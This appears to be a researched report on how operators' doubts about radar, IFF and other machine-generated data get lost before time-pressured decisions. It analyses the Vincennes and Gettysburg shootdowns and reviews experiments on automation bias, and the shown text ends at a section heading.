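# Preserving operators' objections to machine-generated sensor data under time pressure

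## What an objection to sensor data is, and how little time it has

An objection to sensor data is a stated doubt that a machine-generated reading is correct, or that it means what others take it to mean. The reading may come from a radar, a computer that combines data from several radars, or software that flags unusual network traffic. The person objecting is usually an operator, meaning anyone who reads, interprets or relays the data, such as a sailor at a console, an intelligence analyst or an on-call security engineer. The decider, who has the authority to act, is usually someone else, such as a ship's captain or the head of an incident team.

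Much of the evidence on what happens to such doubts comes from inquiries into disasters. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing at the ships that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

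### From echo to decision

A captain who orders a shot acts on information that has passed through a chain of steps. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes this chain aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. A few minutes earlier, the same crew had handled an Iranian P-3, a military patrol plane, without incident, and that encounter is the simpler example.

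The ship's radar received echoes from an object 64 nautical miles to the west. A computer worked out the object's course and speed from successive echoes and opened a track, its running record of the object, under the number 4472. (Ships share tracks over a data link, and when two ships report the same object, their computers give it a single number, so a track's number can change in mid-flight.) A track contains a position, a height and a velocity, but not the type of aircraft. The radar operators on Vincennes could not tell a large contact from a small one, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, as able to identify aircraft types.

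So an aircraft's identity has to come from somewhere else. On Vincennes, an identification supervisor queried aircraft and announced what he thought they were. The software also had a rule that labelled any unknown aircraft flying above 55,000 feet at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots "assumed enemy". Under a regional directive, crews had to give much the same label to every track that originated in Iran, whatever it was doing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later ordered a correction to that directive. The P-3 carried the label "assumed enemy". The display does not show whether a person reasoned out a label or a blanket rule supplied it.

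Operators passed the reading on from their consoles by voice. A tactical information coordinator and an anti-air warfare coordinator followed the track and discussed it over headsets. A more senior officer, the captain's principal adviser on the air battle, summarised what he heard, and the captain decided. Only the captain and his tactical action officer could release weapons. The ship radioed the P-3 to ask its intentions, and the pilot answered that he was on a search mission and would keep clear, which settled the matter.

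A reading often reaches the decision-maker as one spoken sentence. The captain of Vincennes had large screens, but they could not show a track's altitude in real time, and he habitually relied on his operators for the details. Crowe defended this, arguing that a commander in the heat of battle cannot double-check every piece of data and has to rely on the team. If Crowe is right, only the people lower in the chain are in a position to catch an error, and the captain learns of it only if one of them speaks up.

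### Friend, foe and no answer

The most common aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe). A ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with its own code. The answers come in different modes. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, treats Mode II as the military reply and Mode III as the civilian one. Another mode reports altitude. On Vincennes, the computer sent queries automatically once a minute.

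A valid friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing or civilian reply is poor evidence of anything. Iranian military aircraft were known to answer in both military and civilian modes, and Crowe noted that Iranian fighters threatening US ships on 18 April 1988 gave no replies all day. The equipment also fails. Watchstanders on Gettysburg told investigators that the IFF display often showed old data or omitted replies in Mode 5, the newest military mode. If the receiver is broken, operators see no reply from either a friendly jet or a hostile missile, so they can't use IFF to distinguish them.

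A crew can misidentify an object by treating a harmless one as a threat (a false alarm), as Gettysburg's crew did, or by treating a threat as harmless (a miss). In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, whose crew did not fire on it, and 37 sailors died. The US then revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders need not wait to be shot at. Such a change reduces misses by making crews quicker to fire, but it also increases false alarms unless the crews get better information.

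People also introduce errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what the machine fails to report. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, the Gettysburg investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is only partly fair, because a crew at sea has few other sources of information. On the night of the incident, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, the radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and the data link to other units had been dropping out for days.

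### What counts as an objection

A doubt counts as an objection only once the operator puts it into words. If an operator thinks something looks odd but keeps working without saying so, the decider can't use that doubt, and investigators learn of it only if the operator mentions it later, when hindsight has affected the account. The words need not be confident or complete. "Possible airliner" is enough, because it names a reading and an alternative to it.

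An operator can object to sensor data and still obey orders. The sailor who says that a track may be friendly can still press the button when ordered to. The decider keeps the authority to go ahead, and in this report an override is a decision to go ahead despite an objection. (Engineers often use the word for a human correcting a machine.) Separating objection from refusal makes it easier for operators to speak up, since they can raise a doubt without defying anyone.

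The US Navy gives crew members a duty to challenge an error firmly until someone corrects it, which it calls forceful backup. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown.

Objections differ in what they claim, and the difference decides which check can settle them.

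- *The sensor is wrong.* The equipment is faulty, jammed or reporting something that is not there. On Gettysburg such an objection might have run: "Our IFF is unreliable tonight, so silence from that aircraft means nothing." Staring harder at the same display cannot settle this. It takes another sensor, another ship or a radio call.
- *The reading is right and people have misunderstood it.* On Vincennes the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while the captain heard that it was descending. Here a second look at the same console is exactly the right check, and it takes a few seconds.
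- *The data are out of date.* The reading was correct once and the world has changed. In February 2026 the United States struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab; Just Security reports that US intelligence still listed the building as a military target, although satellite images show its separation from the neighbouring naval base between 2013 and 2016. Neither a sound sensor nor a careful reader helps with an old record. Someone has to look at the place again.

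Real cases can involve more than one kind of doubt. An IFF display that shows old replies is both a faulty sensor and a stale record, though the record is seconds old rather than years old. An operator who can only say "that doesn't look right" may not know which kind of doubt they have, and then the decider does not know which check to order.

### The decision window

All of this has to happen inside the decision window, the time between the first warning and the last moment at which acting still helps. For an approaching aircraft, the window is the distance still available divided by the closing speed. Vincennes first detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Its captain wanted to act before the contact came much closer than 10, to leave room for further shots, and Crowe put the closing speed at five to six miles a minute. Covering those 37 miles would take between six and seven and a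 half minutes. By Crist's count, seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire.

The captain had less than the full seven minutes. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided, while he was fighting a gun battle with small boats, and Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. Each step in the chain uses up time, and any objection has to fit into what is left for the person at the end. The aircraft came about a mile closer during every ten seconds of discussion. Some errors also arrive late. The first report that the airliner was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and anyone who wanted to dispute it had to notice it, speak and be believed within that time.

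Other settings allow very different amounts of time. A nuclear attack warning leaves minutes, because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive and the warning centre must first detect and assess it. In the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, the US commander on the scene came to doubt reports of a night attack on his destroyers, and Washington had hours to consider his doubt before its retaliatory air strikes.

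| Setting | Decision window | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile already in flight | Seconds | Impact |
| Aircraft closing on a warship (Vincennes, 1988) | About 7 minutes from detection; about 4 from the captain's first report; under 1 for the decision itself | The last useful firing range |
| Warning of a nuclear missile attack | Minutes | Arrival of the missiles |
| Reported attack at sea (Tonkin, 1964) | Hours | Launch of the retaliatory strikes |
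| Stale entry in a target database (Minab, 2026) | Years | The strike |

The entry for seconds comes from Crowe's description of the Silkworm, a shore-based missile that Iran had deployed around the Strait of Hormuz. Against such a missile there is no time for discussion, so any doubt about the sensor has to be settled beforehand.

As the last row shows, a longer window does not by itself save an objection. Even in air defence, a lack of time may not explain a failure to intervene. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places both of Gettysburg's launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., but investigators quoted by Task & Purpose concluded that watchstanders across the carrier's group of ships had both the information and the time to prevent the incident. That information was spread over several ships, however, so it was not necessarily all available in the room where the captain was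 standing.

Waiting can also get people killed, and objections can be wrong. Eleven weeks before the airliner was lost, the cruiser USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an Iranian fighter that had ignored repeated warnings and kept closing. A sailor who called that aircraft a possible airliner would have been mistaken, and a captain who held fire to check would have let an armed jet come nearer. In both incidents, the aircraft did not answer the radio and approached steadily before the ship fired. A crew that stopped for every doubt would sooner or later be hit, as the Stark was, so any procedure that protects objections has to account for the time it takes and the threats it lets through.

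### Five points at which an objection can be lost

Between a doubtful reading and a better decision, an objection can fail at five points.

1. *No one forms it.* The Gettysburg watchstanders on duty did not know that their IFF system was not working. Without that fact, they had little reason to distrust an aircraft's silence.
2. *Someone forms it and does not say it.* In 1988 the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking the airliner, judged it to be civilian. As Cox tells it, he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had the better picture and did not transmit his view.
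3. *Someone says it and the decider gives it no weight.* An officer on Vincennes called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the label stayed as it was. The calls to cease fire on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown may belong here too, but The War Zone reports that the crew either ignored them or never heard them, and those two failures need different remedies.
4. *Someone weighs it and does not pass it on.* Several people on Gettysburg knew of the IFF faults. Word of them did not properly reach the ship's leadership.
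5. *Someone passes it on and nobody keeps it with the data.* Officials told Bloomberg, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a system separate from the main targeting database.

Gettysburg appears under both the first and fourth points because one failure produced the other. Some of the crew knew about a fault and did not pass it on, so the next watch had no grounds for doubt. The same holds over longer periods, when the person who needs an objection may start work years after someone else wrote it down.

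The sections below follow these five points in order, after a closer look at Vincennes, where several of them occurred within seven minutes.

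## Where an objection gets lost: USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters and airliners shared, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from USS Vincennes destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's radar had tracked the Airbus correctly from the runway, and one officer had told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft. His warning was correct but didn't change the outcome, which makes the case useful for learning how to find where in a record an objection stops having an effect.

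Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation and wrote the findings of fact, opinions and recommendations in the U.S. Department of Defense report. General Crist and Admiral Crowe then each added an endorsement, a covering letter in which a senior officer approves or corrects the work below him. The two officers disagreed on an important point.

For the findings of fact, analysts at a naval laboratory read altitudes, codes and button presses off the ship's computer tapes, often to the second, but the evidence of what people said inside the ship comes mostly from memory. Vincennes recorded its outside radio calls, but the list of recorded circuits does not include internal net 15, the headset circuit that reached the captain, or net 16, its backup. The analysts also could not recover what the captain's and his air adviser's consoles were showing.

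### The seven minutes

The table below compares the sensor record, what was said and the information the decision-maker had. Rows where these differ show where an objection may have been lost. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time, and distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes. The investigators estimated the times of many spoken entries from testimony, so those times are less exact.

| Time | What the sensors recorded | What was said | What the captain was told |
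|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civilian (Mode III) code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy"; several people hear talk of an F-14 fighter | Nothing yet |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 | An F-14 is closing and ignoring challenges |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | An officer calls "possible COMAIR" | The same words; he raises his hand |
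| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Warnings go out on two radio frequencies | His adviser asks to fire at 20 miles; he waits |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles, above 11,000 feet, climbing | Range and altitude reports are still correct | Correct range and altitude |
| 06:53:45 to 06:54:05 | Closing to about 12 miles, above 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots | The tactical information coordinator reports falling altitude | The aircraft is descending and speeding up towards the ship |
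| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, still climbing | | He turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet; the first missile hits | | |

The columns differ at 06:50, when the crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 without supporting evidence in the main computer. They differ again after 06:53:45, when the crew began reporting a descent that the data did not show. The officer's objection came between these two errors.

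### A code from the airfield

The military code was Mode II, number 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code, and its manufacturer told the investigators that it had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment.

The identification supervisor had read the code from a separate IFF box, which showed replies only from a certain distance band, called the range gate. When he selected the airliner as it left the runway, the gate was set over Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed there for the almost 90 seconds that he left the selection in place. Atmospheric ducting that day was also bending radio signals along the sea surface and carrying them much farther than usual. A military aircraft on the airfield could therefore have answered the ship's query, and the box would have shown its code beside the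 airliner's track. Fogarty adopted this explanation and Crist found it plausible, although nobody identified the aircraft that replied.

The code appeared early in the flight and never returned. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator rightly queried the track again and got only the civilian mode. This was the easiest time to object, with the track at 34 miles and more than three minutes left, but the U.S. Department of Defense timeline shows nobody acting on the result. In the same minute, the coordinator reported the track to other ships as an F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" beside it on the large screen, which did not show that the tag was based on a single reply.

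Some of the crew thought they had a second source. Several remembered hearing of an F-14 from the ship's signals-intelligence section. The section denied having said it, but Fogarty thought it probably had. When the track first appeared, the identification supervisor looked it up in the airline timetable. The flight was due to leave at 06:20 but took off at 06:47, so it did not match its timetable entry.

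### "Possible COMAIR"

The officer who objected, whose name the released text blacks out, saw the track rising slowly at 8,000 to 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for commercial aircraft, to Captain Will Rogers and the air adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned whether the track was an F-14.

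The officer formed the objection, voiced it, and got it to Rogers, but it failed when Rogers weighed it because it gave him little to go on. The officer's reason was that the aircraft was climbing, but the witnesses did not recall him saying so. If he had added that it was climbing through 8,000 feet, a report of a descent two minutes later would have contradicted something Rogers already knew. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the message, but that did not send anyone to check it. Two altitude readings from the adviser's console, ten seconds apart, would have shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

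Rogers did have reason to discount the possibility that the aircraft was an airliner. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. These figures overstate the odds that an aircraft was military, because crews challenged aircraft that worried them, and most airliners did not. The force's standing orders also warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft behaving normally until the last moment. Given that warning, the objection "it may be an airliner" would not rule out an attack, even if everyone believed it.

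Rogers also held off for more than a minute when his adviser asked to fire at 20 miles. Crist attributed the delay to the lack of electronic emissions that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. The report does not connect the delay with the objection, though Rogers may have had the objection in mind.

### Climbing on the console, descending on the headset

Fogarty concluded that the altitudes passed over net 15 were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, while his own console showed it climbing. Meanwhile, the ship's computer was sending the correct altitude to other ships over the data link, 10,500 feet at 06:53 and 12,500 feet at 06:54.

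Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the coordinator's testimony. The coordinator recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, then reports of a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The tapes put the airliner at 12 miles at the start of 06:54 and at 10 miles about twenty seconds later, so it passed 11 miles at roughly 06:54:10, just after Rogers had turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came too late to influence the decision. But Rogers recalled hearing of a descent before he decided, and Crist wrote that the adviser was describing a diving attack during the final minute and forty seconds. These accounts cannot all be right, and without a recording of the circuit nobody can choose between them with confidence.

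Three other watchstanders supported the coordinator, but Crowe doubted that they had reached the conclusion independently. The findings of fact support his doubt. One radar operator, whose console had no altitude display, reported hearing that the target had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet. Another said he had announced a decrease over a different circuit without giving a track number, but a colleague did not remember hearing any such report there. Several people remembered a height of 7,800 feet. "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind", one of them testified. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but about half a minute after the missiles hit it. Fogarty used this to explain one witness's memory, and it may explain some of the others. A captain who counted four separate reports might have been hearing one report that others repeated.

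Two officers were in a position to catch the error. Crist wrote that the air adviser would have seen the climb if he had looked quickly at the console in front of him. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He was also speaking to the task force commander by radio for the ship, about both the gun battle and the air situation. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who should have provided a double check, was new to the post. He spent the last two minutes struggling with the button sequence for assigning a missile, while a missile operator pressed one request button more than 20 times.

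The tactical information coordinator told investigators that he broke in whenever the circuit was free so that the command team would not forget the aircraft while it fought the boats. By the end he was reportedly shouting. The Navy expects this kind of persistence as part of what it calls forceful backup. Here his persistence spread a false report, so a decision-maker can't treat insistence as evidence that the speaker has read the console correctly.

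### Why would an operator report a descent?

Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps for help because the witnesses' accounts differed so much from the tapes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief and disregards whatever doesn't fit.

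The crew already had a scenario in mind. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and on three of the previous four days they had flown patrols from 07:00, close to the time the airliner took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and the ship was already in a fight. An operator who believed that a hostile fighter was attacking would expect it to descend and speed up. Scenario fulfilment explains well why the error went in that direction and why nobody nearby questioned it. It is weak evidence of what one man was thinking, because the specialists inferred it afterwards from a single event. Crist nevertheless called it the most reasonable explanation. Fogarty wrote that such distortion "may have played a major role", and that after the report of the military code the coordinator appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario he already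 had in mind.

Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator had called out ranges, which were falling, and listeners had taken them for altitudes, or that he had confused the two numbers on his own display. The coordinator's recollection supports this explanation, because he remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, while the radar had it at almost 13,000 feet.

According to the track-number hypothesis, the airliner was mistaken for a descending aircraft because of how the computers handled track numbers. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. Sides had numbered it 4131, and Vincennes adopted that number when the system recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, sent out the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. As Cox tells it, Rogers then asked about 4474,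 the number he remembered, and learned that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft.

The tapes support part of this. At 06:52 a fire-control operator on Vincennes selected track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots, for five seconds. The ship's later message gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the radar had measured about 380. The speed of 4474 explains the 445-knot figure better than anything else in the report.

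The reported descent is harder to explain this way. Fogarty's timeline contains no question from Rogers about 4474. The computer dropped that track forty seconds after the operator had selected it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Anyone who asked about the old number in the final seconds would have found no aircraft under it. Fogarty's own dismissal does not settle the matter, because he ruled out a different possibility, that two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once. *The Vicennes incident*, an article written more than five years later, used his unclassified data to test the mix-up, and its abstract calls it only "one possible explanation". Judging by the tapes, the old number may well have distorted the reported speed, but it is an unlikely explanation for the altitude reports on net 15.

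### What the frigates knew

Two crew members on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, thought the track was the regular Iran Air flight. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. An observer in the same room described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The ship's captain, David Carlson, noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane.

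How firmly Carlson believed the aircraft was an airliner is less clear than the usual account suggests. Cox writes that he reached that conclusion but did not transmit it. The findings of fact record a narrower judgement, based partly on how far from Sides the aircraft would pass and on what an F-14 could do to a ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* says the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft, but that Carlson put the evidence together only as the wreckage came down. If so, part of his objection may have formed too late to be sent.

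The operators on Sides had already formed their view, and there was a channel for reporting it. At 06:53 Sides broadcast the last warning to the airliner on the international distress frequency, addressing it by its civilian code. The radio talker on Vincennes recalled that he was about to give a final warning himself when another ship spoke first. Sides could have told Vincennes what its operators thought in the time it took to warn the pilot, who Fogarty believed was probably not listening.

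The second frigate, Montgomery, seems to have had nothing to contribute. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* reported unnamed officials' claim that both frigates' radars had shown the aircraft level or rising. Fogarty found that Montgomery never gained radar contact with it. His finding deserves more trust because it rests on testimony and an exhibit. The task force commander, who agreed to the shot, had no usable live data link, so he could not check what Vincennes told him. He had asked only that the ship warn the aircraft first.

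### Would accurate reports have changed the decision?

Crowe thought not, having gone through the errors one by one and found none critical. An attacker could send a civilian code or none, so the stray Mode II reply meant little. Without that reply, the track would have kept the label "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, so flying in one proved nothing. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Crowe saw the real difficulties as the gun battle, an aircraft from a military airfield flying straight at the ship, unanswered warnings and very little time, none of which accurate reports could have removed.

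Crowe is right that correcting any single error leaves much of the case for firing. Captain Rogers recalled 16 indicators behind his decision. Three were false: the military code, the loss of height and the apparent move into an attack position. Three more, such as the F-14's ability to carry anti-ship missiles, mattered only if the aircraft was an F-14. The other ten would have stood even if every report had been accurate.

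But Rogers received the errors together, and they supported one another. The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing, unless the aircraft had shown hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Rogers got the identification from the false code and much of the evidence of intent from the false descent. Without them, he would have had an unidentified aircraft that was climbing along an airway and not answering its radio. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought a captain who relied only on his computer system might not have fired, and he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

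The timing of a correction also matters. By 06:54 Rogers had been thinking of the aircraft as an F-14 for several minutes, and the correct altitude might well not have changed his mind, as Crowe believed. If the crew had withdrawn the F-14 identification at 06:50, when the repeated query returned only the civilian mode, the report of "possible COMAIR" a minute later would not have conflicted with another identification. Crowe asserted, without offering evidence, that the team would have behaved no differently even then. Still, the attack on the Stark was on Rogers's mind, and he might have fired at an unknown aircraft. An accurate picture would have improved the passengers' chances, but nobody can calculate by how much.

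Crowe takes the gun battle as given, but critics question how it began. Carlson later wrote that Vincennes had started the fight, in response to what may have been only warning shots at her helicopter, and that her crew "hankered for the opportunity to show their stuff", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. If he was right, Vincennes had created part of her own time pressure, and the best time to object was before the airliner took off. Fogarty found instead that the boats had fired on the helicopter and later turned towards the ships, though he also recorded that Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the engagement. Neither Carlson nor Crowe is a neutral judge of how much the errors mattered. Those aboard Carlson's ship had kept their doubts to themselves. Crowe had announced after the shootdown that the aircraft was diving, outside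 its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on each point.

### What the investigators recommended

Several recommendations dealt with the displays. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and asked for broader work on separating crucial data from the rest. Later display research took up that work. These changes would let a captain see a contradiction without waiting for someone to point it out.

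Other recommendations concerned the people who pass reports on. Crowe wrote that the air adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm or reject important reports, particularly any that change the picture as the captain nears the firing point. Fogarty wanted the coordinator's position strengthened and the adviser relieved of his duty as radio talker. He also proposed live missile exercises in which some of the target drones fly like airliners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci added psychological testing for Aegis operators.

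Crowe's confirmation rule is the most useful of these for protecting an objection, because it assigns someone to check a report when a false one would do the most harm. It would have caught the false report of a descent if the officer had a few seconds and looked at his console. It would not have protected the "possible COMAIR" report, which did not change the captain's picture and so might not have counted as important. The declassified recommendations include no procedure for answering a crew member who offers a different identification, and they do not require a nearby ship to report one.

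## Getting operators to form an objection and say it

The officer on Vincennes who called out "possible COMAIR" had to reach a judgement that did not simply copy the team's, and then say it to someone who could act. Psychologists have run experiments on how operators form such judgements. Most of the evidence on speaking up comes from accidents and from training in aviation and medicine.

### When people follow a machine that is wrong

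The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. Researchers now divide automation bias into errors of omission (missing what the machine fails to report) and errors of commission (acting on its wrong advice). In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those volunteers did worse at monitoring than volunteers without the aid. They also followed wrong advice that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

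Few such experiments have used military subjects. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether the aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, the person gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an adviser (described as either an AI or a human analyst), and could then change the answer. The experimenters made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

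In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this error was therefore impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

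Even the higher rates understate how often bad advice made people abandon a correct answer, because they include cases where the first answer was already wrong. During practice, the public had identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers and a tenth of the cadets'.

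Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people are more likely to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice. Their trial counts cast doubt on this. They counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch to the correct recommendation, and the total matches the number of easy rounds with an AI adviser, so the 45% appears to include people whose first answer was already right. On the same rough assumption about first answers, the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed, and the public accepted about a fifth.

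How people used information about the adviser's reliability matters more to a ship's captain. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. The public sample changed theirs almost as often for one as for the other. Cadets, at least, seem able to give a machine's advice less weight if somebody tells them its reliability is in doubt.

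The public sample came from an earlier run of the same exercise, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conducted in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that larger group, people did respond to the adviser's stated reliability. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it more accurately. If military crews follow the same pattern, a short familiarisation course could increase their over-reliance until longer training corrects it.

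The West Point comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one course, they took the test three years after the public did, and they were better at the task to begin with. They also worked alone, with no superior officer waiting for an answer. The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct the machine when it gave no output, so it does not cover the problem Gettysburg's crew had with IFF replies that never appeared.

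### How time pressure changes the picture

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate to help them. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved their accuracy overall and reduced the loss of accuracy under time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert whose unaided estimate had been right accepted a wrong one from the AI. This happened no more often under time pressure, though the resulting errors were larger.

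Researchers can measure how far advice pulls someone's estimate by dividing the change the person made by the change the advice called for:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging like this is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew when time was short. But averaging hides the disagreement, because a colleague who reads "40%" cannot tell that the expert and the AI were 20 points apart.

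Experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while working with it relied on it more, so an operator's confidence after seeing the machine's answer is a poor sign of independent judgement.

Other experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation when hurried, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they depended on it less. The pathology experiment is too small to settle the question. Its 28 experts and 20 images give 560 pairs of estimates, so a 7% rate means about 40 reversals at most, too few to reveal a moderate difference between hurried and unhurried work. The West Point experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds also hid parts of the aircraft. The results may conflict because the tasks differed.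 Someone who needs a minute to check the machine will probably trust it when hurried, while someone who can judge the picture at a glance may not read the advice.

### Protecting the first judgement

The most direct remedy is to have operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's. On a ship, an identification operator could enter "probably friendly, on the landing path" before the computer's label appears. The cadets and pathologists all answered before seeing the machine's answer, but neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so the results don't show whether answering first helps.

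Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made that comparison in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on a nutrition task with 199 people. Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when the design made them think first, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Crews may dislike these designs too, and people under fire often work around a display they dislike.

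Recording a private first judgement takes a few seconds, but it does not help if the operator is guessing. A procedure that protects first answers protects wrong ones too, and the public scored 52% in the aircraft test. The procedure also works badly when everyone has heard the same rumour. An operator on Vincennes who had been expecting an F-14 all morning might well have written "F-14" on his own. The best time to record a first judgement is when the track appears, before discussion begins and while there are still minutes left.

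Delaying the machine's answer is easier for operators because they don't have to commit themselves, but it may be less effective for the same reason, since some will just wait. A delayed warning of a real missile could get the crew killed, so a ship's system should never hold back the track itself. It could show position, speed and height immediately and withhold only the inferred identity for a few seconds.

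Practice with planted machine errors gives operators a reason to check. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew whose radar labels have been right for months has had no practice catching a wrong one. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system and exposed some of them to wrong advice during training. Those people checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not completely solve the problem.

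Of these remedies, planted errors suit a warship best because they take time only in training, not in combat. However, if every surprise in the simulator turns out to be a machine fault, the crew will learn to doubt genuine alarms, so instructors also need to include real threats that look odd.

### What the crew of Gettysburg knew and said

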